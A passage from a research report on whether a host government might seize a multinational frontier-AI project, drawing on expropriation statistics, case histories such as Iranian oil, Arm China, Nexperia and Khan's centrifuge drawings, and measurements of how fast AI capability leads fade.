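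The rule also assumes that the host decides once, with V and L at their usual values, but the host could wait for the best moment. Opp compares the host's position to holding a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price whenever this becomes worthwhile. Cole and English, in *Direct Investment*, distinguish expropriation out of desperation from expropriation out of opportunism. For a host of an AI project, the opportune moment would be just after a breakthrough. Suppose that the new model is worth five times the usual V for the seven months that its lead lasts. At a 10% discount rate, the threshold rises from 5.7% to 23%, even though a host that stayed in would still receive its usual share of the more valuable model.

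A host also has less reason to stay in if it fears its partners. In Ethier and Markusen's model, the company can also defect by replacing its local partner with a new one, and the members of a joint project could move the work elsewhere or shut it down. If there is a 10% risk each year that a partner will end the project and leave the host with nothing, the expected income from staying in falls by half, and the threshold for a seven-month lead doubles to 11%. At a risk of 50% a year, the threshold is 34%. Kill switches meant to prevent seizure could add to the host's fear, since a partner might use them in an unrelated dispute.

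The danger is greater if whoever moves first can gain a lasting advantage. The host would then risk ending up under someone else's control, which is much worse than receiving nothing. Each member might seize what it can reach mainly because it expects the others to do the same, even if they would all prefer to stay in.

Threatened punishment may not be carried out. The Hickenlooper Amendment, which the US Congress passed after Brazil nationalised a telephone company in 1962, required the president to cut off aid to governments that seized American property and failed to meet their obligations within six months. Thomas and Worrall recount that the US invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution of three American oil companies. Having already lost the aid, Sri Lanka then nationalised virtually all the other petrol distributors. The US had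 effectively abandoned the policy by 1973.

Opp points out a similar problem with asking other industries to help punish the host. If a host seizes one company's plant but treats another company well, the second has little reason to give up a profitable business. Joint punishment is more plausible when a single owner controls both companies. A treaty among chip-producing countries might provide some of the same unity, but their firms would still want to sell to the host.

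Even with C at zero, the rule includes a heavy punishment, because the partners never let the host back in. Thomas and Worrall recognise that such a threat is suspect, since both sides could gain from a new deal after a seizure. In a simple version of their model, efficient investment requires the host to have a discount factor of at least 0.5 if the company would stay away for ever, but at least 0.71, meaning a considerably more patient host, if the two sides would renegotiate. In the stay-or-seize rule, the threshold for a seven-month lead at a 10% discount rate rises from 5.7% to 14% if the partners would readmit the host on its old terms after five years, and to 31% if they would do so after two. The partners might well be tempted to readmit the host, because it would have chips and power that they need.

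Finally, the rule assumes that the joint project keeps renewing its lead, so that staying in brings sV every year forever. If outsiders catch up with the project for good after two years, loyal members lose V as well, and the threshold is again 31%. If outsiders catch up with the project as soon as they would with the seized model, no share below 100% is enough to keep a member in.

Under Forethought's proposal, countries that join would agree not to train their own frontier models. This would help the project stay ahead, but it would also leave the host's partners further behind if the host seized the project, and so lengthen the host's exclusive period. Forethought proposes "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing AGI, without assuming that the project will stay ahead indefinitely. If the host thinks AGI will be the last model that matters, it is in the final period of Thomas and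 Worrall's model, where the promise of later gains no longer deters a seizure. The partners would then have to rely on punishment, their own copies of the AGI model, or locks that work.

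## Statistics of past expropriations: does foreign know-how protect a plant?

In the bargaining models, foreign know-how protects a plant because the host would run it badly alone. Governments have taken enough foreign property for us to check whether this holds in practice. *Price or politics?* (Duncan, 2006) cites an estimate that developing countries seized assets worth $10 billion between 1956 and 1972, nearly a quarter of the stock of foreign direct investment in 1972. According to *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek, 2014), more than half of the world's expropriations between 1922 and 2006 happened from 1970 to 1976.

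Researchers usually follow Kobrin's *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (less developed countries) (1980) and count expropriations in "acts". An act is the forced divestment of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year, so it can cover a single factory or a whole oil industry.

### What governments take

Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* reports that mining, oil and other primary industries account for about 40% of acts of expropriation but only about 22% of developing countries' output. Hajzler and Rosborough's *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* (2016) shows that the pattern has lasted. It counts 162 acts in 44 developing countries between 1990 and 2014, with 44% in resources and 11% in public utilities. Venezuela accounted for almost a quarter of the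 162 acts, but the mix of sectors looks much the same without it.

One possible explanation is that know-how protects factories. Hajzler lists this among the usual explanations, since the advantage of foreign management over local or state management is greater in many manufacturing and service industries. But oil and railways also matter more to national security, and mineral profits rise and fall with prices while the host government's share may not. Hajzler and Rosborough add that governments usually negotiate mining and utility contracts themselves, and that a later government often justifies a seizure by calling its predecessor's deal unfair or corrupt. A joint AI project would be like a mine in this respect, because its terms would come from politicians whom the next government may despise.

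The comparison with output also exaggerates how much governments prefer to seize resources. Hajzler found that resources made up 35% of foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated, against 16% in other developing countries. The periods don't match exactly, but 35% is close to the share of resources in what governments took, which was about 40%. Hajzler attributes the higher share of investment to risky governments selling mineral rights cheaply to attract investors. In Venezuela in the 1990s, for example, some royalties fell to 1% of revenue. The difference between sectors is therefore rather weak evidence that know-how deters expropriation.

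### Sudden gains in value

Mineral prices predict expropriation better than dependence on foreign know-how does. Duncan studied seven minerals in 27 developing countries from 1960 to 2002 and found 50 expropriations in 2,408 observations, each covering one mineral in one country in one year. They comprised 20 seizures of assets, 12 forced increases in the government's stake and 18 tax rises that broke the original contract. Of the 50, 37 happened in the 1970s, when real prices averaged 32% above their long-run mean. None happened from 1990 to 2002, when prices averaged 33% below it.

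Prices can't be the whole explanation, because they were slightly higher on average in the 1980s than in the 1960s, yet Duncan counts 12 expropriations in the 1960s and only one in the 1980s. Perhaps governments had less left to take by the 1980s, since the share of world copper exports from mines in which governments held a stake had already risen from 2.5% in 1960 to 43% in 1970.

The pattern is the same in the oil industry. In *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2002. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The result holds after they control for lasting differences between countries, so it doesn't just reflect a few governments that were always hostile to foreign companies.

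The evidence on political unrest is much weaker. Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, tried to repeat a 1980 study that had linked internal violence to expropriation in 50 countries. With the published data, violence explained at most 6.5% of the variation in expropriation. Minor thinks economic trouble matters more, and notes that unstable export earnings were the strongest predictor in the original study. Duncan found no link between expropriation and economic crises, but the two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since a mineral boom also makes export earnings unstable.

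A breakthrough would raise the value of an AI facility much as a price boom raises the value of a mine, after the members or owners have already agreed their terms. The strength of the parallel depends partly on who gets the windfall. The mineral exporters of the 1960s relied largely on export taxes, which rose much less than the companies' profits, so the old contracts came to look like very bad deals. In a joint project with fixed shares, the host's income would rise in proportion to the project's.

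Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, ran 2,468 oil and gas contracts from 38 countries through a tax simulator to see how much the host government receives when the oil price rises by a dollar a barrel. At a price of $60, the host's share of that dollar ranged from 5 cents in Bulgaria to 69 cents in Libya. The US would hold 52% of the equity in Forethought's proposed project, so its share of a windfall would be about the same as Indonesia's, which was 54 cents. A founder with just under 2% would get a smaller share than any host in the sample, so a breakthrough would tempt it much more to seize the facility.

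The parallel fails in other ways. A boom raises the price of everyone's copper, and the mine is still there when the boom ends. An AI breakthrough gives one project an advantage only until others repeat it, so the host would have to act within months. The price of copper is also public, whereas staff at the host's site might know about a breakthrough before the partner governments did, which would give the host time to prepare.

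### The host's own expertise

Stroebel and van Benthem also test whether a host country is more likely to expropriate when it has its own expertise in oil and gas. They measure that expertise by the total amount of oil and gas the country has ever extracted, on the theory that people learn by producing.

The test used 2,641 observations, each covering one oil- or gas-producing country in one year. An increase of one standard deviation in past extraction (roughly, a typical difference between observations) went with a rise of 0.79 percentage points in the yearly probability of expropriation. The figure for the oil price was 0.84 points, so expertise mattered about as much. A rise of 0.79 points is large if expropriation in oil is anywhere near as rare as in Duncan's observations, where it happened in only about 2% of them.

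The contracts suggest that companies take the host's expertise into account. Governments in more experienced countries received more of each extra dollar, about 2 cents more for one additional standard deviation of past extraction. According to the theory, a capable host is less tempted to take everything if the company gives it more of the windfall. If so, the 0.79 points measure only the temptation that remains after companies adjust their terms.

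Stroebel and van Benthem call their contract results suggestive, and the same caution applies to the expropriation results. A country that has pumped oil for decades has more experience, but probably also more wells that foreign companies have already paid for and can't move. The analysis controls for current production and income per person, but not for the money sunk in the fields. Some of the apparent effect of expertise could therefore be the ordinary obsolescing bargain.

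Still, this is the most direct statistical evidence for the claim that copyable weights make seizure more tempting. Hosts that could manage without foreigners seem to have expropriated more often, and a host with a finished AI model can at least run it without them.

### What oil production lost

Know-how can be valuable but still not valuable enough to stop a seizure. Çakır Melek compared oil output per worker in four countries with that in the US, averaged over the five years before and after each expropriation. Each country's value in the year of expropriation is set at 100, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

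| Country and year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1967 | 37.8 | 26.6 | −30% |
| Colombia, 1974 | 194.4 | 77.5 | −60% |
| Peru, 1985 | 158.5 | 74.5 | −53% |
| Venezuela, 1975 | 130.9 | 86.4 | −34% |

Lost know-how doesn't explain all of these large losses. After the takeovers, the industries hired many more people without a matching rise in output, which would have lowered output per worker even if every engineer had stayed. Peru's figure also looks worse because American productivity jumped in the 1980s. In Algeria, production itself kept growing, but more slowly.

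The foreign experts did leave, though. In 1962, foreigners made up 53% of Algeria's oil workers and 98% of the managers and engineers. By 1971, they made up 5% of the workers and 28% of the managers and engineers. Çakır Melek modelled Venezuela's oil industry on the assumption that local workers can't fully replace foreign ones. The model reproduces 80% of the path of productivity from 1961 to 1980, and the change in the workforce is a key part of the explanation. Çakır Melek also uses it to estimate that nationalisation cut the industry's profits over those two decades by 65%.

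Venezuela nationalised its oil anyway, as did almost every major oil producer in the developing world in the 1970s. One possible reason is that oil sells for so much more than it costs to produce that even an inefficient owner gets most of the money. Stroebel and van Benthem cite estimates that national oil companies are 21% to 48% less efficient than private ones, and calculate that this might add about $5 to the cost of a barrel that sells for $46, a loss of about a tenth of revenue. Çakır Melek's figure of 65% of profits is far higher, but it also reflects the exploration that the companies stopped doing.

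Even under the worse estimate, the oil host does better than the AI host in the earlier stay-or-seize rule. At a 10% discount rate, keeping 35% of the former profit indefinitely would give Venezuela about six times as much, relative to what it seized, as an AI host would get from a seven-month lead.

Venezuela's companies also had plenty of warning. Exploration and employment began to fall in 1957, 18 years before the takeover, while the companies pumped more from the fields they already had. In Çakır Melek's model, Venezuela would have lost more at first from a sudden nationalisation, because activity would have dropped abruptly, but less in the long run. A host planning to seize an AI facility would have an even stronger reason to act without warning, since the AI model would probably keep running, while partners who saw the seizure coming could call their best researchers home.

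### Poorer hosts and private owners

Most of these hosts were developing countries, which are not much like the US. But Duncan found that expropriations in Australia and Canada also came during price booms, so being rich and democratic doesn't remove the temptation. (Among the developing countries, democracies were more likely to expropriate.) However, Duncan's definition includes extra taxes aimed at one industry, and a government that would impose such a tax might never send police to seize a plant.

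Hajzler and Rosborough found that weaker legal protection for investors was associated with more expropriation only where corruption was above average. Among less corrupt governments they found no clear relationship, so their data don't show whether stronger legal guarantees would restrain a host like the US.

The victims in all these studies were companies. A company can sue, refuse to invest again and ask its home government for help, which may not come. The partners in a joint AI project would be governments, some of them military allies of the host or suppliers of its chips. They could punish the host in ways no mining company could, and for that reason past expropriation rates probably overstate the danger.

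The military stakes, however, raise the risk of seizure. An oil ministry wanted revenue and control over the country's resources. A government that expected frontier AI to decide or prevent a war might accept losses that the ministry would not have. None of these datasets includes an asset with that kind of military value, or separates out assets whose know-how the host could copy in full, so Duncan's 2% a year can't be taken as the probability that a host will seize an AI facility. The direction of the effects carries over better, especially for windfalls and expertise.

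### Complex technology or changing technology

A technology might protect its owner from expropriation because it is hard to operate, or because it keeps changing and the host country needs the next version. Copyable weights weaken only the first kind of protection.

*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) comes closest to separating the two. It covers 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and uses the parent company's share of ownership to measure who won the bargaining, because a strong host can make the parent give up part of the subsidiary. Kobrin found no general shift of power to the host, though power might shift where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the company's operations elsewhere. Where technology kept changing and companies spread production across many countries,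 power shifted very slowly, and the company could even grow stronger.

This evidence favours change over complexity, but not decisively. Kobrin's results depend heavily on research and development spending, and research-heavy industries tend to have products that are both complicated and quickly outdated. Ownership shares are also very different from seizures. A host that lets a computer company keep all of its factory may have wanted the factory more than a share in it.

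Complexity gives a plant some protection from expropriation, but change in the technology looks like the more durable protection. The oil industry offers a little evidence for this. Oil fields in the 1970s were complex enough to run that output per worker fell by a third or more when the foreigners left, yet governments took them anyway. Kobrin notes that the companies later regained some bargaining power as production moved into deep water and older fields needed more advanced methods. These changes made the work harder, but they also made some of what the host countries had learned less useful. A country can eventually learn a complex technology that doesn't change, which is presumably why past extraction works as a measure of expertise.

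Technological change protected these companies partly because they did most of their research outside the host countries. Kobrin cites figures for 1982 showing that American parent companies did $37.6 billion of research and development at home, while $260 million, less than 1% as much, was done by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries. A government that seized one of the subsidiaries' factories got the current product but little of the research into its replacement.

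A joint AI project could easily do the opposite and keep its research teams, their records and the computers for their experiments in the host country. The host would then seize much of the laboratory along with the product, and would lose only the people who left. MacAskill's plan to put half of the computing capacity abroad doesn't rule this out, because the project could use the chips abroad to serve customers and do all its research in the US. Where the researchers work may matter more to the partners than where the chips are.

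## Case histories: what happened after a takeover or a copy

Individual cases can sometimes show how quickly a host country got a seized plant working, and whether output fell because engineers left or because customers did. Averages over many expropriations can't show either. The oil takeovers have the longest records, but chip designs and centrifuge drawings are closer to model weights, because much of their value lay in copyable knowledge.

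### Oil in Iran and Mexico

In the spring of 1951, Iran nationalised the oil industry of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the British firm that later became BP. Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951) put the company's output at 700,000 barrels a day in 1950, more than a third of all Middle Eastern production. Its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. After the takeover, exports almost stopped. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) records only one foreign sale in the first year, of 300 barrels to an Italian merchant ship.

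This doesn't prove that Iran couldn't manage without the British, because the country lost its foreign staff and its customers at about the same time. According to the encyclopedia article *Abadan Crisis*, the British cabinet ordered all British personnel out of the oilfields in August 1951, and all but about 300 administrators out of Abadan. The Iranians had expected to hire other foreigners and then train their own people quickly. But the US, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, Pakistan and West Germany refused to provide technicians, and only Italy agreed.

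Britain also blocked Iran's hard-currency accounts and acted against buyers of its oil. In July 1952, according to doc.surf's *Abadan Crisis*, the Royal Navy intercepted the Italian tanker *Rose Mary* and forced it into Aden, then a British territory. With so few buyers, even a fully staffed industry would have sold hardly any more oil, so the export figures don't show how well Iranians could run the wells and the refinery. But Iran's search for foreign technicians suggests that it thought it needed them.

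Buyers could stay away because other producers replaced the oil. Norouzi (2025), in *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*, notes that Anglo-Iranian raised production at its refineries in Europe, Australia and elsewhere in the Middle East. Total Middle Eastern oil output still grew by about 10% a year from 1951 to 1953. Then a coup overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. *Resource Imperialism and Resistance* recounts that a consortium of the world's major oil companies then took Anglo-Iranian's place. Iran had held its industry for little more than two years and had earned almost nothing from selling its oil abroad.

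A host that seized an AI model would be less exposed to this kind of boycott, because it could use the model in its own army, ministries and laboratories without selling anything. An embargo on chip sales to the host would hurt it more, though only gradually.

Mexico had carried out a similar takeover in March 1938. *Petroleum Development in Mexico during 1938* (Garfias, 1939) reported that the government took the companies' properties, offices and records. EBSCO's *Mexico Nationalizes Foreign Oil Properties* describes a brief American embargo, an end to US Treasury purchases of Mexican silver, and a break in diplomatic relations with Britain. The companies also organised a boycott, which covered raw material supplies as well as oil sales, according to Mexico Business News' *Mexico's Oil and Gas Roots*.

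Yet Mexican output fell only 6%, from 48.5 million barrels in 1937 to 45.5 million in 1940. It was 43.9 million in 1945 and 73.9 million in 1950. Mexico used much of its oil at home and produced less than a fifth as much as Iran, so it needed far fewer foreign buyers. Some of the oil it produced after the takeover also came from a new field at Poza Rica, where a British-owned company had opened wells in the mid-1930s. Thayer Watkins of San José State University estimates that these wells added about 14 million barrels a year, although such wells decline after the first few years.

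In the oil industry, a host country can fall years behind technically and still gain a great deal from a seizure. Pemex, the state company that inherited Mexico's seized fields, later fell behind. According to World Oil's *The Last Barrel*, Exxon ran the first three-dimensional seismic survey in 1967. Nearly a decade later, Pemex found its giant Cantarell fields by mapping signs of oil that fishermen had spotted on the water. But Cantarell produced 2.1 million barrels a day at its peak in 2003, about eight times Mexico's entire output in 1955.

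### Arm China and the company seal

The British company Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. Its Chinese business is a joint venture, Arm China. In June 2020, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*, Arm and the other shareholders voted 7 to 1 to replace the venture's chief executive, Allen Wu. Wu refused to leave. He had the company seal, the stamp that makes documents binding in Chinese business, and for almost two more years he ran Arm China with increasing independence.

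The dispute over control of Arm China ended in April 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that Arm went to court to get new registration documents and a new seal, and that two co-chief executives replaced Wu. Arm (2022) then announced that a unanimous vote of Arm China's board had settled the matter.

Chip designs are files, like model weights, and Wu's dispute with the shareholders did not affect the designs Arm China already had. It is unclear whether Arm withheld newer designs during the dispute. If it did, the damage would have been gradual, because chipmakers keep using a design for years.

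Under Ethier and Markusen's model, Arm China would have had good reason to stay loyal because it depended on Arm for its next designs, but Wu held out for 22 months. Perhaps Arm never seriously threatened to withhold the designs, or perhaps Wu cared more about keeping his job than about the venture's future. The second possibility is worrying for a joint AI project, because a leader deciding whether to seize the facility may also have more at stake personally than the country does.

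Arm eventually got its new seal through the Chinese legal system. If the host state itself had carried out the takeover, the other shareholders would have had nowhere to seek a remedy.

### Nexperia: one production line, two governments

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker, once part of Philips, that makes simple components such as transistors and diodes. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. S&P Global (2025) reported that Nexperia's research leadership remained in Europe, along with plants in Hamburg and Manchester that make wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips). But about 80% of its capacity for finished products was in mainland China, most of it at an assembly and test plant in Dongguan.

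On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited a threat to crucial technological knowledge on European soil. Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had allegedly tried to transfer technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. These measures were milder than expropriation because Wingtech kept its shares and production could continue.

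China retaliated within days. On 4 October, its commerce ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese units from exporting certain finished components, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Later that month, headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. In its update of 19 November, Nexperia said it was still selling wafers directly to customers. It accused the Chinese units of refusing to pay for wafers, misappropriating the corporate seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Dutch government suspended its 50-day-old order that day as a show of goodwill, but the court's measures stayed in force and the company remained split in two.

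The Dutch half then had the European wafer plants but could not use the Chinese half's assembly plants, which no longer received European wafers. Zhang (2026) reports in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that Nexperia China says it delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months. Nexperia as a whole used to ship more than 110 billion products a year, about 70% of them from Dongguan, so the Chinese half was delivering chips at a little over half of Dongguan's earlier rate. Some of these chips probably came from old stock, because headquarters estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese units had enough wafers and finished products for several months.

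To replace the European wafers, Nexperia China turned to Chinese manufacturers and a 12-inch wafer process that its Dutch parent doesn't have in Europe. It announced small batches in March 2026. China Daily describes mass production by August, but Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* calls the output of July and August "risk production", meaning trial runs before full volume. The head of Nexperia China told Yicai that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026.

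So the Chinese half needed roughly a year to replace what it had lost. This was a fairly easy case, because the components are mature and, according to S&P Global, a 12-inch plant in Shanghai had been increasing production since 2024. A country that lost access to the most advanced AI chips would have a much harder time.

The Dutch half has taken losses too. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $2.04 billion, only about 1% below 2024, but the split affected just the last three months of 2025. Nexperia has since been adding capacity at its own sites and at outside manufacturers. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, presumably in large part because it no longer counts Nexperia's sales as its own.

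The dispute continues. Nexperia is suing for $2 billion in damages and alleges that Wingtech and others set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control, and the court there has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or risk penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Court-appointed officials are looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

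Splitting the production line let each side hurt the other, but they still broke apart, and the Chinese half is now close to operating without the European half. MacAskill's split decryption key would create a similar dependence, which should last longer because, if the file is properly encrypted, nobody else can supply the missing part of the key.

### Centrifuge drawings from Urenco

Urenco is one of the closest precedents for a joint AI project. It makes gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by concentrating the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The UK, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop them together. The countries wanted commercial plants but couldn't fund them alone, according to a book extract published by Simon & Schuster.

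A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the consortium in May 1972. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) records that within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo without proper clearance. In late 1974, he had 16 days of unsupervised access to the advanced German G-1 and G-2 designs so that he could translate them into Dutch. A veteran of the programme, cited in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, explained this carelessness by saying that the Dutch partner was "in a hurry" to set up the German machine. In December 1975, Khan left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

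Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, two years and four months later. It had reached only about 3% at that stage, according to the Washington Institute, and its main plant at Kahuta began operating around 1980. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) summarises a television interview in which Khan said that Pakistan reached 90% by early 1983 and had a weapon ready in December 1984. Khan had good reason to boast, but Laufer also dates Pakistan's first bomb's worth of uranium to the mid-1980s. Getting from the drawings to a weapon therefore took about nine years, even with an expert who had worked inside the programme and knew whom to call for parts.

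Other countries did much worse with the same family of designs. Iran started its programme in 1985, obtained blueprints in about 1987 and eventually bought some 2,000 components, but spent the years until 1997 trying to get a centrifuge to work. Libya admitted that it had failed to build a working centrifuge despite help from a European expert. It later bought 20 assembled machines and large quantities of parts, but inspectors who examined the parts and a machine shop in January 2004 found everything still in boxes. The drawings contained only part of what a country needed. Outsiders who downloaded Kimi K3 had far less trouble.

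Pakistan's copies also became very outdated. The designs that Khan copied could deliver an estimated 2 to 5 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment output) a year. By 2004, Urenco's machines were approaching 100. A company selling reactor fuel could hardly have competed with machines 20 to 50 times weaker. But Pakistan wanted bombs, so it didn't matter how good Urenco's newest centrifuge was. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a total capacity of 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year was enough to produce the uranium for several bombs.

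The argument that a seized AI model soon loses its value has an important exception. If the host wants the model for a fixed task, such as designing a particular weapon, it can finish the task with an old model. But it needs to keep improving the model if it wants to stay ahead of rivals in business or cyberwarfare.

Pakistan also escaped most of the punishment. The US cut off economic and military aid in April 1979. But after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, it needed Pakistan's help, and Laufer writes that no meaningful sanctions followed. A Dutch court convicted Khan in absentia of espionage in 1983, but the conviction was overturned on appeal in 1985 because he hadn't received a proper summons.

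A host might also try to keep the foreign researchers by force. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took laboratories and scientists from Germany and Austria. One of the scientists, Gernot Zippe, went from a detention camp in 1946 to a Soviet institute, where Zippe's team developed the basic design behind modern centrifuges. Nuclear Engineering International cites a hard-to-check estimate that German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by as much as five to ten years. The Soviet Union got about ten years of work out of Zippe but couldn't keep the design to itself, because Zippe left, was working for a German firm by 1956, and later patented it.

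### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* took the risk of seizure seriously. It expected that the authority couldn't defend a plant against the country around it and that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token.

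They relied instead on spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. The authority would also keep the stockpiles small and, where practicable, too diluted for bombs. A seizure would then clearly warn everyone else without giving the host an immediate advantage. The committee estimated that a host would need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

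The first protection, balance, could work for AI if the partners had recent copies of the model and enough chips to run them. The delay is harder to reproduce, because the host of an AI facility might be able to use the model on the day it sent soldiers in, leaving its partners without a year to prepare. Locks on the weights could delay the host, but only until it broke them.

Even this plan would have left the US with an advantage at the start. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the US throughout the transition, so the US would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed. This was unlikely to reassure other countries. A joint AI project that opened its first large site in the US and built the others later would give the US the same kind of advantage until the other sites were finished.

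The committee also thought that disclosing theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or possibly no time at all, because so much of the American lead was practical know-how that people could gain only by making weapons. The slow progress in Iran and Libya fits that view. But model weights are a product of practical experience, so sharing them gives away much more than sharing a theory.

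The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union rejected the version that the US took to the United Nations. The report overestimated how long the American lead would last. It said that the situation would have changed profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after the report. A host that counted on a long exclusive period could make the same mistake.

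### The American export order of June 2026

A state can also cut off foreigners' access to an AI model without seizing anything. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the order applied even to foreign nationals living in the US. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

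The US government didn't have to take over a building, persuade engineers to stay or learn how to run anything. Anthropic kept its staff, chips and research, so the asset stayed current. But unlike a seizure, which would be a way of using the models, the order was a way of denying them to others. It gave the government no new control over what the models did, and American customers lost access to them too.

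Partners in a joint project face a similar practical danger if they have only a connection to the host's data centre. They could lose access to the model in a day, without any use of force. A rule about foreign persons could also apply to the project's own staff. A Dutch or Japanese researcher at an American site might need a licence to work on a model they had helped train. Such an order would break the agreement, but it would look much less dramatic than a seizure, and the partners might find it harder to agree on a response.

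### Working without the makers and staying current

The takeovers and the copying differ most in how soon the new holder had something that worked.

| Case | Did it work without its makers? | Did it stay current? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1951 | Unclear, because the boycott stopped nearly all exports | Too short to tell |
| Mexico, 1938 | Yes, with 6% less output by 1940 | No, but the oil kept its value |
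| Arm China, 2020–2022 | Yes, for existing designs | Unclear |
| Nexperia China, 2025–2026 | Partly, at a little over half of the earlier rate | Probably, with a new process and Chinese wafers |
| Pakistan's centrifuges, from 1975 | Yes, after more than two years | No, but well enough for bombs |

Each of these assets depended on something else to be useful. Oil wells need crews, Nexperia's assembly plants needed wafers, chip designs need factories, and Khan's drawings needed a whole industry of suppliers. An unlocked model is a finished file, so a host that had one and the right chips would avoid most of the delay. The cases therefore probably understate the first-day gain from seizing an AI facility, and Pakistan's two years can't be used to estimate how long such a host would have to wait.

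These cases are more useful for judging whether a seized asset stays current. Nexperia China had to develop a new process, and Pemex and Pakistan fell behind even though each had decades to catch up. A host that seized a model would also need to do new research, in a field that moves much faster than oil exploration or centrifuge design. The comparison could still mislead, because a seized AI model, unlike a copied centrifuge, might do some of the research on its own successor.

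## Measurements of how fast a lead in AI disappears

Two things can be measured from the moment a host seizes a model. The first is the exclusive period, which lasts until somebody else has a model as good. The second is how far newer models have moved ahead of the seized one, which can still be measured after the exclusive period ends.

No state has seized a frontier model, so the evidence has to come from ordinary competition, mostly from comparisons between closed and open-weight models. These comparisons suit the problem fairly well, because losing access to the host's model matters much less to its partners once they can download an equally good one.

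### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and Kimi K3 scores 157.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had reached each level of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) an average of 3.5 months after closed ones, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points. It varied a lot, and it closed for about seven weeks in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

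In May 2026, Epoch AI used a finer method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI tested significance by recalculating the scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as level if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is very probably worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Six months is the better guide for a host, because even a probable lead has value.

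The measured lag may still be too short, because of where the count starts. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro clearly passed it in November. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April 2026 but didn't reach Gemini 3 Pro. The stricter version of Epoch AI's method put K2.6 five months behind, because the first closed model to beat it had come out five months earlier. But a host that seized GPT-5 on its release day would have kept its lead over open-weight models for about eight months.

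Epoch AI also publishes the release dates and scores of record-setting models. The gaps between consecutive releases, rounded to whole months, are as follows.

| Record-setting model | Until another developer matched it | Until an open-weight model matched it |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 3 months | 7 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 7 months | 9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 months | 8 months |
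| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 month | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 4 months | 6 months |

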